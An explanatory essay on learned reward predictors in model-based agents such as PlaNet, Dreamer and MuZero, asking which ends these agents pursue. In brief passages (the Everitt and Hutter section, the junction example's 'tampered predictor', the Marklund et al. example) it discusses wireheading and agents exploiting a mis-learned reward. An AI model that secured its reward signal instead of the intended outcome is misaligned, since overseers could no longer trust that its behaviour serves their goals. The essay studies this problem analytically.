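# Learned reward predictors in model-based agents and which ends they encode

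## What a reward predictor is and why it raises a question about ends

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trial and error. At every time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A cleaning robot might receive 1 when it reaches its charger and 0 otherwise. A designer has usually written the code that computes this number. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide to the field for philosophers of mind, describes the reward as the researcher's way of communicating what the agent should achieve. The term "environment's reward" means this number exactly as the environment, or the designer's code, returns it.

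An agent that grabbed the largest reward on offer at each step would do badly, because large rewards often lie many steps away. The usual objective therefore adds up all future rewards and gives less weight to those that arrive late. In their survey of the field, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, write this sum, the return, as

J = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

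where r₀ is the reward of the step the agent is about to take and γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.9, each further step of delay takes a tenth off what a reward counts for. The first reward in the sum carries no discount, so a reward that arrives on the fifth step counts for 0.9⁴ of its size, or about 0.656. A rule that fixes what the agent does in each state is a policy, and the aim is a policy with the highest expected return.

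### Reward, predicted reward and value

A value function is a learned estimate of the discounted sum of future rewards from a given state. In a corridor five steps long that ends in a target worth 4, with no reward along the way and a discount factor of 0.9, the last square before the target has a value of 4. The squares further back have values of 3.6, 3.24, 2.92 and 2.62. Each square still has a high value because of where it leads. In Haas's example, grinding coffee beans has expected value as a step towards a cup of coffee, though only the coffee is worth having in itself.

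A reward predictor estimates the reward of a single step. It is part of a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from the agent's actions. Many world models represent the situation in a compressed internal code, the latent state, and the predictor takes that code as input and outputs a number. The agent stores the steps it has taken and the rewards it received, and training moves the predictor's output towards the recorded reward. Moerland and colleagues count the reward function as technically part of the model and then set it aside as the easier part to learn, since it adds only one more number to the prediction. That is reasonable as engineering, but it may also help explain why the predictor gets less attention than its role in the agent's choices deserves.

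A reward predictor differs from the "reward model" used to train language models, which learns from human preferences between answers and then supplies the training signal itself. A reward predictor always estimates a separate number, returned by the environment, and its estimate can be wrong.

Whether an agent has a reward predictor depends on its type. A model-free agent learns a policy or a value function directly from experience. A model-based agent also has a model that it can query, so it can try several actions from the same state without taking them in the environment. Moerland and colleagues reserve the term "model-based reinforcement learning" for systems that use a model and also learn a policy or value function covering the whole state space. Their definition excludes PlaNet, an agent that learns a world model and searches it before every action but stores neither a policy nor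 a value function. Common usage is looser and includes it. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) complain that the field struggles to define the two families precisely and that it has a standard mathematical model of an environment but not of an agent.

World models generate imagined rollouts, sequences of steps that never happen in the environment. In decision-time planning, which PlaNet uses, the agent compares many rollouts, takes the first action of the best one, and then plans again. PlaNet's successor, Dreamer, instead trains in imagination, using the rollouts to improve a policy that can then act without search. MuZero, a game-playing system, searches before each move with a model that must predict rewards, values and promising moves accurately but need not predict what the board or screen looks like. In all three, predicted reward affects which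 actions the agent selects, though in different ways.

### Final and instrumental ends

An end is final if the agent pursues it for its own sake, and instrumental if the agent pursues it because it leads to something else that it pursues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the distinction with a chain of reasons: helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. Eventually the answer has to be that something is simply good, an idea for which the entry cites the opening of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. The entry is about what is good, whereas the question about an artificial agent is what it pursues, and an agent may pursue something worthless for its own sake. The same structure still applies to the agent's ends.

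The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) is a closer guide to pursuit. It separates intrinsic from instrumental desires and allows one desire to be both. For example, a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. The entry also describes realizer desires, which people tend to forget. Someone who wants to be civil, and so wants to refrain from shouting at a noisy passer-by, sees restraint as an instance of civility rather than a means to it. An agent heading for a rewarding state might want that state as a means to something else or as an instance of it, which is one reason "it wants the target" is ambiguous.

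In reinforcement learning, final ends seem to correspond to reward and instrumental ends to value. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, apply this mapping to human goals and show how badly an agent can behave when a learned reward function mixes the two. In their example, a common state gives a reward of 0 and takes a long time to leave, an intermediate state gives −1, and a goal state gives a large reward M but sends the agent back to the common state. Suppose the learned reward function wrongly assigns M/20 to the intermediate state. If M is 100 and the common state takes about a thousand steps to leave, the learned function gives 5 per step for staying in the intermediate state, but an average of only about 0.1 per step for a full round trip. An agent that maximizes the learned reward therefore stays in the intermediate state and receives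 a true reward of −1 per step forever, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues study machines that learn what people want, so their result doesn't directly apply to an agent's own reward predictor. But it does show why anyone listing an agent's final ends should not count value as reward.

The translation assumes, though, that there is one reward. Once an agent learns a predictor there are two, and they can differ.

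According to the reward hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a received signal. This is a claim about which goals rewards can express, so it doesn't make the environment's reward the agent's goal by definition. A particular trained system may or may not have taken on the goal its designer wrote down. The hypothesis also holds only under certain conditions. Abel and colleagues report that a preference ordering fits a standard reward function only if it obeys five axioms, one of which requires that any two outcomes be comparable. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats separately the case where the goals are the agent's own subjective desires and the case where they belong to the agent's designer.

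### Two targets

An agent is at a junction, with target T1 five steps away in one direction and target T2 five steps away in the other. Reaching T1 gives a reward of 4, reaching T2 gives a reward of 2, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent has learned both rewards correctly and plans by adding up predicted rewards. The designer then cuts T1's reward to 1, and the agent has no chance to observe the change.

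| Plan | True worth before the cut | True worth after the cut | Agent's own score after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to T1 | 4 × 0.656 = 2.62 | 1 × 0.656 = 0.66 | 2.62 |
| Go to T2 | 2 × 0.656 = 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

The agent goes to T1 and collects a reward of 1 where it could have had 2. There are at least three ways to describe this behaviour. The agent may want T1 itself, and would go there whatever the reward. It may want reward and be mistaken about where to find it. Or it may want whatever its predictor scores highly, in which case going to T1 is not a mistake. This last description could mean two things. The agent might want the things that happen to score highly, which at present means T1, or it might want high scores as such. Only an agent that wants high scores as such would be equally content to get them from a tampered predictor.

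A model-free agent would go wrong here too, but it would take longer to recover. Suppose it stores a value for each square on the way to T1, and each visit to a square overwrites that value with the reward received plus the discounted value of the next square. The first trip after the cut corrects only the last square. The correction then moves back one square per trip, so the agent makes five trips to T1 before the value of setting out for it drops to 0.66. A planner whose predictor has fully updated after one visit to T1 chooses T2 the next time. This speed is one of the attractions of a reward predictor, and it also makes the predictor look much like a belief.

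*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues that systems that search forward through a model of their environment can do something reasonably called acting for reasons. This is a reply to the objection that such programs want nothing, so the question does not arise. *Machine learning, functions and goals* defends the more modest claim that reinforcement learning produces agents, because it is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs. Both claims leave open which reason moved the agent at the junction.

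### Five candidate answers

1. The environment's reward: the agent pursues the number the environment returns, and its predictor is a fallible estimate of that number.
2. The content of the predictor: the agent pursues the situations its predictor scores highly, and the environment's reward is merely what shaped those scores.
3. The value function or the policy: the agent's ends lie in whichever learned component settles its choices, even where the reward predictor disagrees.
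4. Something that reward is only evidence for: the agent pursues an outcome the designer had in mind, and treats rewards as clues to it.
5. No determinate end: several descriptions fit the agent equally well, and no further fact picks one of them out.

Everitt and Hutter (2016) work out a design for the fourth in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. They propose agents that use the reward signal to learn a utility function, which ranks outcomes. They aimed to remove the incentive to wirehead, which means securing the reward signal itself instead of the outcomes it was meant to mark.

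Standard accounts, including all of those above, split a world model into a descriptive part, which represents states, and a prescriptive part, the reward function. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) suggests, more radically, that the two may instead emerge together from the agent's goal. A reward predictor already fits the split poorly, because it learns as a description does, by correction against recorded facts, but the planner uses its output as a standard for choosing.

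### Observations that would separate them

The most obvious test is to let the agent visit T1, retrain its predictor on what it finds, and see whether it switches to T2. A switch would not show whether the agent's end was reward or lay in the predictor, because we would expect it in either case. If reward was the end, retraining corrected a false belief, and if the end lay in the predictor, retraining replaced that end with another. The switch would rule out only an attachment to T1 that survives retraining.

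A better test lets the agent give up a little reward to see T1's current reward before it sets out. Suppose the evidence makes rewards of 4 and 1 equally likely at T1. Without looking, the better plan is to go to T1, which has an expected value of 1.64. An agent that looks first can go to T1 when the reward there is 4 and to T2 otherwise, which raises the expected value to 1.97. An agent that pursues the environment's reward and treats its predictor as fallible should therefore give up as much as 0.33 to look. A planner that treats the predictor's average of 2.5 as final would give up nothing. A positive result is more informative than a negative one, since an agent may decline to look only because its world model cannot represent what it would learn.

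We can test whether the value function or policy determines the agent's choice by changing one component and leaving the others alone. If the agent searches only three steps ahead and meets no reward within that distance, its score for heading to T1 comes entirely from the value function at the edge of the search (0.9³ × 3.6, which is 2.62 again). If we correct the predictor so that it outputs 1 at T1 but leave the value function unchanged, the agent still goes to T1. The predictor's output at T1 therefore has no effect on this agent's choice at that moment.

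To test whether an agent pursues reward itself or what the reward stands for, we need a case where it can get one without the other, such as a lever that gives a reward of 4 when no target has been reached. The agent must have learned what the lever does, because otherwise it may ignore the lever only because it doesn't know about the reward. If it knows and still ignores the lever, it is either treating reward as evidence of something else or has some other end altogether.

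The evidence that an agent has no determinate end would be messier. Small changes that ought not to matter, such as the length of the search or the starting square, would move the agent from one apparent end to another, and no single end would predict all of its behavior. On the interpretationist theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, to have a desire is to behave in ways that make it legitimate to ascribe that desire, so if two ascriptions do equally well, no further fact determines which is correct. On other theories of desire, the agent's internal workings could still settle the question.

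Before running these tests, a researcher has to read the algorithm and find which number each candidate action or policy update is scored against, since testing the predictor is wasted effort if the agent chooses by its value function. The next step is to measure the divergence, meaning any difference between the predictor's output and the environment's reward for the same step. Without a divergence, the two reward-based candidates for the agent's end favor the same action everywhere. The researcher then changes the reward or a component and records what the agent does. Only then can the results be interpreted, and this will still take some philosophy, because two people can agree on every figure in the table above and disagree about whether the agent made a mistake.

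## Tracing what plans are scored against in PlaNet, Dreamer and agents given their reward

An agent that compares options must assign each one a number, and a step in its algorithm keeps the options with higher numbers or makes them more likely next time. To find out what the agent's choices depend on, a reader can work backwards from that step to the components that produced the number, and check whether they were trained and on what data. The reader also needs to know whether the step runs before each action or only during training. The diagram at the front of a paper rarely shows all of this, because a box labeled "reward" may feed every choice the agent makes or just one term of a training loss.

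*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers in model-based reinforcement learning often define a world model narrowly, as a learned transition function plus a reward predictor. PlaNet and Dreamer both fit that definition and have very similar world models. They differ in the algorithm built around the model, which determines the role of predicted reward.

### PlaNet searches before every action

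*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, an agent that controls simulated bodies from camera images, in tasks such as swinging up a pole on a cart or catching a ball in a cup. Besides its reward predictor, PlaNet learns a transition model, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. It also learns to reconstruct the camera image, which helps training but is not used in planning. The reward predictor's training loss is in effect a squared error.

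Before each action PlaNet runs the cross-entropy method, a search that narrows a probability distribution over action sequences round by round:

1. Start with a broad distribution over the next 12 actions, centered on zero.
2. Draw 1,000 action sequences from it.
3. For each sequence, run the transition model forward once from the current latent state and add up the predicted rewards.
4. Refit the distribution to the 100 sequences with the highest sums.
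5. Repeat the drawing, scoring and refitting until there have been ten rounds, then output the mean of the distribution for the current step.

A single decision therefore uses about 120,000 predicted rewards. After the next image arrives, PlaNet throws the distribution away and searches again from scratch.

The score in the third step is the undiscounted sum r̂₁ + r̂₂ + … + r̂₁₂, where r̂ is the predictor's output. It includes no value function at the end, so a reward just beyond the horizon does not affect the score. PlaNet repeats each action two to eight times, depending on the task, and learns to predict the total reward over the repeats, so 12 planned actions cover 24 to 96 environment steps.

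At the junction from the previous section, PlaNet would score the trip to T1 at 4 and the trip to T2 at 2. If someone then edited the predictor to output 1 at T1, the next search would favor T2 with no further training. In *Evolutionary Planning in Latent Space*, Olesen, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) list among the advantages of planning that one can inspect what the agent plans to do and even change the objective while it runs. Their agent drives a simulated racing car. It mutates a 20-step plan and executes the first action of the plan with the highest total predicted reward. It searches differently from PlaNet but also scores plans by summing predicted rewards.

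In the PlaNet paper, Hafner and colleagues also ran the same search on the true simulator, which replaced both the learned dynamics and the learned reward. This is about as close as one can get to PlaNet with its reward supplied. On the running cheetah, the agent scored 662 with the learned model and 656 with the simulator. The gap was widest on a task in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, where the scores were 832 with the learned model and 964 with the simulator. Because dynamics and reward were replaced together, the comparison doesn't isolate how much of a gap comes from the reward predictor. It does show that two agents can perform almost identically when one scores its plans with the environment's reward and the other with an estimate of it.

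They also trained a single PlaNet agent on all six tasks without telling it which task it faced. It solved them all, though it learned more slowly than agents trained on one task each. The agent had to infer the task from the images. Its reward predictor reads the latent state formed from those images, so recognizing a cheetah or a cup also determines what counts as a good outcome. This makes it hard to separate the agent's perception from its standard for choosing actions.

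### Dreamer's world model and its losses

Dreamer learns the same kind of world model but drops the search. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version. Most later work builds on the third, DreamerV3, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) gives its equations.

DreamerV3's latent state has two parts, a memory h and a code z:

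hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

The memory h summarizes the past, including the last action a. The encoder q produces the code z from the memory and the current observation x. The dynamics predictor p predicts the code from the memory alone, which lets the model run forward without observations.

Three small networks, called heads, read the latent state sₜ = (hₜ, zₜ). One reconstructs the observation, one predicts the reward r, and one predicts a continuation flag c, which is 1 if the episode goes on and 0 if it ends. The recorded data train all three through one loss:

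L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | sₜ) − ln p(rₜ | sₜ) − ln p(cₜ | sₜ)

Each term in the first loss is large when a head gave low probability to what happened. A second loss trains the dynamics predictor to match the encoder's code, and a third, with a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to produce codes the dynamics predictor can predict. The reward head assigns probabilities to a set of exponentially spaced values and outputs their weighted average, so the same settings work for very small and very large rewards.

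Hafner and colleagues start the reward head's output weights at zero, a training detail that matters for the question of ends. With random weights, the untrained head could predict large rewards, which delayed learning. In effect, the actor was optimizing for rewards that existed only in the head's predictions.

The second comes from an experiment on what shapes the latent state. The researchers stopped either the reward and value gradients or the reconstruction gradients from reaching it, and found that DreamerV3's performance depends mostly on reconstruction. The latent state therefore mostly encodes what helps to reproduce the observation, whether or not it has anything to do with reward. The reward head is a fairly thin layer on top. That suggests one could retrain the head for a different reward without relearning the rest of the world model, although the experiment didn't try this.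 The same reasoning doesn't apply to MuZero, which never reconstructs its observations.

### The imagined rollout and the mixed return

DreamerV3 improves its policy, the actor, on imagined rollouts. Each rollout starts from the latent state of a moment the agent actually experienced. The actor chooses an action, the dynamics predictor supplies the next latent code, and this repeats for 15 steps without generating any images. The reward head then predicts a reward for each step, the continuation head predicts where the episode would have ended, and the critic, Dreamer's value function, estimates a value for each step.

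Fifteen steps is short for a game that lasts thousands, so the score for each step combines the predicted rewards with the critic's estimate of what lies beyond:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ·cₜ·((1 − λ)·vₜ + λ·Rₜ₊₁), with R_T = v_T at the end of the rollout

Here r and c come from the heads, v comes from the critic, γ is the discount (0.997) and λ is a mixing weight (0.95). The paper writes vₜ where the usual textbook form and the 2019 version of Dreamer use the value of the state that the step leads to. If λ were 0, each step would count one predicted reward and use the critic's estimate for the rest. If λ were 1, the score would add up every predicted reward in the rollout and use the critic only at the end.

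The junction shows what the mixture does. Keep the discount of 0.9, and suppose we correct the reward head so that it predicts 1 at T1, while the critic still holds the old values of 2.92, 3.24, 3.6 and 4 for the squares on the way. A rollout that reaches T1 on its fifth step works out, from the last step back, like this:

| Step | Return, with λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 5 (reaches T1) | 1 |
| 4 | 0.9 × (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1) = 1.035 |
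| 3 | 0.9 × (0.05 × 3.6 + 0.95 × 1.035) = 1.047 |
| 2 | 0.9 × (0.05 × 3.24 + 0.95 × 1.047) = 1.041 |
| 1 (leaves the junction) | 0.9 × (0.05 × 2.92 + 0.95 × 1.041) = 1.02 |

The predicted rewards alone would give 0.66, and the outdated critic alone 2.62. The mixture gives 1.02, which is below the 1.31 for going to T2, so training would already start turning the actor towards T2. With a rollout of only three steps, as with the three-step search in the previous section, the correction would have no effect until the critic's values changed.

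The critic learns to predict these same returns, so most of its information about reward comes through the reward head. To improve value estimates in environments where rewards are hard to predict, Hafner and colleagues also train DreamerV3's critic on stretches of real experience, using the rewards the environment returned, at 0.3 times the weight of imagined experience. If the reward head had a systematic error, these recorded rewards would partly correct for it in the critic.

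### How the return changes the actor

The actor's update raises or lowers the probability of each imagined action according to how its return compares with the critic's estimate for that state:

change in log π(aₜ | sₜ) ∝ (Rₜ − v(sₜ)) / max(1, S)

An action that did better than the critic expected becomes more likely. S is the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns, and dividing by it lets one setting work across tasks. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor exploring.

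In the first Dreamer (2019), Hafner and colleagues instead used the fact that every part of an imagined rollout is a neural network. They computed how a small change in each action would alter the later latent states and, through them, the predicted rewards and values, then adjusted the actor to raise those predictions. The actor thus learned from the reward predictor's gradient as well as its output, whereas DreamerV3 uses only the output, in the form of the return. In both versions, the actor is scored only on predicted rewards and the critic's values, apart from the bonus for randomness.

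The comparison with PlaNet shows how much the critic adds. After five million environment steps, the first Dreamer averaged 823 across 20 control tasks and PlaNet averaged 332. The 2019 paper also found that learning a value function made Dreamer less sensitive to the length of the imagined rollout. The two agents differ in both search and value function, so the gap in their scores shouldn't be attributed to search alone.

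### What a trained Dreamer consults when it acts

According to Hafner and colleagues, DreamerV3 chooses its actions in the real environment by sampling from the actor "without lookahead planning". The 2019 Dreamer algorithm also samples its actions from the actor, after computing the latent state from the history so far, and adds some noise during exploration. To choose an action, the agent needs only the encoder, the memory and the actor.

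A trained Dreamer agent would therefore behave the same without its reward head, critic and image decoder. The reward head helped train the actor, but the agent no longer uses it to compare anything. If we changed the reward head's output at T1 after training, PlaNet would head for T2 on the next step, while Dreamer would keep going to T1 indefinitely.

This matters for anyone who wants to locate the agent's ends in its reward predictor. In PlaNet the predictor's output determines each choice, so the claim is about the present. For a fully trained Dreamer the claim has to be about the past, that the predictor explains why the actor came to prefer what it does. That may still be a good explanation, as a person's upbringing can be. But if the actor has learned something slightly different, as it may well have after training on a finite number of 15-step rollouts, its choices will follow what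 it learned and not the predictor's output.

DreamerV3 normally trains its world model, critic and actor together while it acts, so a change in the reward predictor affects behavior through later updates. Once learning is switched off for deployment, changing the predictor no longer affects the agent's behavior.

The journal version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. It reports that Dreamer, using a single configuration, outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks. It also reports that Dreamer was, to the researchers' knowledge, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data or a designed curriculum.

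In the 2023 preprint, the Minecraft agents received a reward of 1 for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, such as a log, a stone pickaxe and an iron ingot, with small adjustments for health lost and regained. They received this reward only once per item in each episode, and their observations included the largest number of each item they had held so far. An accurate reward head therefore has to predict a reward for the first log of an episode but not for the fifth, so it does not score logs highly as such. The agent also has to collect some items repeatedly to make the next one, so it gathers the later logs for the sake of the pickaxe, as an instrumental rather than a final end.

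### Dreamer 4 and rewards added to recordings

DreamerV3 keeps acting and receiving rewards, so experience can correct its reward predictor. Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), lacked this source of correction. It learned Minecraft in three training phases, entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, and never acted in the game while it was learning.

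In the first phase a large video model learns to predict what will appear on the screen, given the player's keyboard and mouse actions. Reward plays no part. In the second, the researchers insert extra inputs, which they call agent tokens, that tell the model which task is in force, and add two heads that read them. One head learns to imitate the recorded players and the other learns to predict reward, both up to eight steps ahead:

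L = −Σ ln p(aₜ₊ₙ | hₜ) − Σ ln p(rₜ₊ₙ | hₜ), with n from 0 to 8

Here h stands for the model's output at the agent token.

The third phase trains the policy in imagination. Rollouts start from recorded moments, and the reward head scores them. A new value head learns from the same kind of mixed return as in DreamerV3, and the policy improves. Only the policy and value heads change in this phase. The policy is therefore optimized against a reward head that was fixed at the end of the second phase and that no new experience can correct.

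The researchers defined 20 tasks and used the events logged in the recordings to label each task as accomplished or not, which gave sparse rewards of 0 or 1. The environment's reward, in the sense used here, is thus the output of labeling code run on the recordings. During evaluation, a fixed sequence of task prompts leads the agent towards the diamond. Dreamer 4's reward predictor estimates the reward for a different task with each prompt, and someone outside the agent chooses the prompt.

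The agent tokens can attend to everything else in the model, but nothing else can attend to them, so changing the task changes the predicted rewards and the policy's actions but not the prediction of what a given action will do to the world. The engineers had to build in this split between the descriptive and prescriptive parts of a world model, which philosophers tend to assume. They also trained the video model's dynamics only on ordinary stretches of play, leaving out the extra successful sequences given to the reward head, because too much success in the data would have made the dynamics predictions optimistic.

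Dreamer 4's policy update also penalizes the actor for straying from the imitation policy of the second phase, so both human play and predicted reward shape the actor. The update uses only the sign of the difference between the return and the critic's value, not its size. In the junction example with the corrected reward head and outdated critic, the returns of 1.02 for T1 and 1.31 for T2 both fall short of the critic's 2.62, so the update would treat both trips as equally bad until the critic's value for the junction dropped below 1.31. DreamerV3 would start to favor T2 immediately because it uses the size of each shortfall.

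In 1,000 hour-long episodes in new worlds, Dreamer 4 obtained an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and a diamond 0.7% of the time. It did better than it had before training in imagination, and the improvement was larger for harder items. Dreamer 4 does not search before acting, so during play the policy head appears to select actions on its own, as the actor does in earlier versions.

The pattern has since spread to agents built on pretrained vision-language models, which take in images and text. In *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on latent states and use the rewards it predicts in imagination to improve the policy, which chooses the actions in the environment. One change is that their reward model learns from latent states the world model predicted several steps ahead, because a reward model trained on observed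 states would face unfamiliar inputs once imagination began, and more so with every step. They also fit the critic to real returns before using it to guide the policy.

### Agents whose standard is supplied

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, plans with the rules of the game. The rules determine which positions follow from a move and who has won, so the program does not need to learn a reward predictor. Olesen and colleagues contrast games, where the rules supply the world model, with problems such as driving, where nobody can write one down. MuZero plans without the supplied rules and learns a reward predictor instead.

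AlphaZero is given the result of a finished game, but a search in the middle of a chess game rarely reaches checkmate. It therefore scores the positions where its search stops with a value network trained on the results of games it played against itself. These learned values usually decide between two moves in the opening.

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a 2022 position paper by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposes an agent whose cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures something like the agent's discomfort. A trainable critic predicts future intrinsic cost. The agent plans by searching for actions whose predicted consequences have a low total cost. Because cost is reward with its sign reversed, this closely resembles Dreamer's combination of reward and critic, except that training cannot change the intrinsic cost.

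In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost seems to encode the agent's final ends. The cost is a fixed function, but its input is a representation of the world that the agent learns. If training changes which situations share a code, the function will assign its low costs to different situations. A designer who wants an immutable end therefore has to worry about the encoder as well as the cost. The design is only a proposal, so nobody can check how large this problem would be in practice.

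Planners that work towards a goal image do without reward altogether. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model for robot arms, receives a picture of the desired result and encodes it. The planner then searches for actions whose predicted outcome has a code close to that of the picture. In outline, the cost of a plan is

cost = distance(predicted code at the end of the plan, code of the goal image)

*Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) describes such a search in detail. For robot manipulation, the planner draws 300 action sequences, computes their costs with the world model, refits its sampling distribution to the best 10, repeats this 15 times and executes the first action of the best sequence. If the cost were replaced with a sum of predicted rewards, this would be PlaNet's planner with different settings.

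Here the user sets the robot's goal by supplying a picture, and can change the picture between tasks. The measure of closeness to the picture is still partly learned. If the encoder gives nearly the same code to an upright cup and a tipped one, the planner will count either as success, even with no error in any reward predictor. Strictly, the agent's goal is to reach states whose codes are close to the picture's, and whether that matches the goal its user gave it depends on the encoder.

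The table lists what scores the options in each system, including the version of PlaNet's search that ran on the true simulator.

| System | What scores its options | Learned or supplied | When the score enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | Sum of predicted rewards over 12 planned actions | Learned from recorded rewards | Before every action |
| PlaNet's search on the true simulator | Sum of the simulator's rewards | Supplied | Before every action |
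| Dreamer and DreamerV3 | Predicted rewards mixed with the critic's values | Learned; DreamerV3's critic also learns from real rewards directly | In training only; the actor then acts alone |
| Dreamer 4 | Predicted rewards mixed with a value head, plus a penalty for straying from imitation of human play | Learned from labeled recordings | In training only, with no search in the algorithm |
| AlphaZero | Result of the game where the search reaches one, a value network elsewhere | Rules supplied, value network learned | Before every move |
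| LeCun's 2022 proposal | Intrinsic cost plus a critic's forecast of it | Intrinsic cost supplied, critic learned | During planning |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Distance between the predicted code and the goal image's code | Goal image and distance supplied, code learned | During search, before acting |

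## Reading the ends of MuZero and other value-equivalent models

MuZero searches before every move, like PlaNet, and combines predicted rewards with learned values, like Dreamer, but its world model doesn't have to reproduce what the agent observes. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that, with such a model, MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without a simulator of the rules, and set what was then a record across 57 Atari games. Such a model also makes the agent's ends harder to read, because two models of this kind can assign the same value to every situation but predict rewards at different steps.

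### Three functions and a tree

MuZero's model consists of three connected neural networks:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

MuZero's representation function h turns past observations into a latent state, s⁰, where the superscript counts imagined steps. In Atari, h receives the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a candidate action, and outputs the next latent state and the reward it predicts for that step. The prediction function f takes a latent state and outputs its value, v, and the policy prior, p, which gives a probability to each action. MuZero's reward predictor is therefore part of g, and its value function is part of f.

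Before each move, MuZero grows a tree of imagined futures from s⁰. It does this in short passes called simulations, 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari. One simulation works like this:

1. Start at the root and keep taking the action with the highest selection score, until the path reaches an action that the search has not yet tried from that point.
2. Call g to get the predicted reward and next latent state for that action, and f to get the new state's value and policy prior. Add the new state to the tree.
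3. Estimate the return of the whole path, and update the running average of every action along it.

The selection score is

Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · c · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average return estimate for the action so far, P is its probability under the policy prior, N(s, a) counts how often the search has taken it, N(s) is the total for all actions from that state, and c is about 1.25. An action that the prior favors gets a large bonus at first, which shrinks as the search keeps trying it. The return estimate for a path of l steps, counted from the root, is

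G = r¹ + γ·r² + … + γˡ⁻¹·rˡ + γˡ·vˡ

After the last simulation, MuZero picks its move at random, in proportion to how often the search took each action from the root. It follows these counts more strictly as training goes on. The search rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest estimates in the tree, so doubling every predicted reward and value would not change how MuZero picks its moves.

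At the junction from the earlier sections, T1's reward has dropped from 4 to 1, and T2's is still 2. Suppose g already predicts 1 at T1, the values of the squares on the way are out of date, and each square offers only the step forward. The first four simulations towards T1 stop short of it, so each returns 2.62, entirely from the outdated values. The fifth and all later ones reach T1 and return 0.66. The average is 2.23 after five visits and takes twelve to fall to 1.31, the score for T2. A search of ten simulations would therefore still choose T1, while a search of 50 could switch to T2, although an outdated policy prior would keep sending simulations to T1 for longer. PlaNet would switch at its next search and Dreamer only after further training, while whether MuZero switches depends on how many simulations it runs.

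### What the loss trains

Training starts from a recorded position, runs the model forward for five steps with the actions the agent really took, and compares its outputs with three targets:

loss = Σ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c·‖θ‖², with k from 0 to 5

The first term compares the predicted reward with u, the environment's reward for that step. The third compares the policy prior with π, the share of visits that each action received in the search at that position. The last is a standard penalty on large weights, with its own constant c. In Atari the value target z is

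zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γ·uₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁹·uₜ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰·νₜ₊₁₀

where ν is the search's own estimate of value ten steps later. The value function thus learns from ten recorded rewards at a time, and the reward predictor influences it only through ν, so errors in predicted reward spread to it less easily than to DreamerV3's critic.

MuZero's policy prior is trained to match the results of its search, and after enough training it can be good enough to replace the search. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested a trained MuZero on Atari with a single simulation per move, which amounts to following the policy prior alone. It still played well, and its average score rose only slightly with more simulations, levelling off at about 100 per move. In Go, playing strength rose much more with longer search. A trained MuZero agent that plays Atari without search therefore no longer uses its reward predictor, just like a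 trained Dreamer agent. When it plays with search, it uses the predictor to score every imagined step.

### In Go the value function carries the end

MuZero's reward predictor does not learn what winning a board game is. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the result of a board game as a reward of 1, 0 or −1 on the final step, but they state in their appendix on training that they omit the reward loss in board games, and their summary of the equations sets that loss, lʳ, to zero for games. The value target in these games is the final result. A footnote in the main text mentions a squared error "for rewards and values" in chess, Go and shogi, which is easy to misread as saying that the reward loss is used.

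In board games, MuZero's search does not use predicted rewards. These games have no intermediate rewards and the discount is 1, so the return estimate G reduces to vˡ, the value of the position where the simulation stopped. Game results never correct the reward output of a MuZero trained on Go, so the view that an agent's ends are whatever its reward predictor scores highly does not apply here. The policy prior also steers the search, but it learns by copying earlier searches, so only the value function learns about winning directly from game results.

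MuZero's search uses the network's predicted value even for finished games, whereas AlphaZero's takes the result from the rules. MuZero can also search past the end of a game, where the network has been trained to keep predicting the same value. If the network gave a lost final position a value near 1, MuZero's search would not correct the error, as AlphaZero's would on reaching that position.

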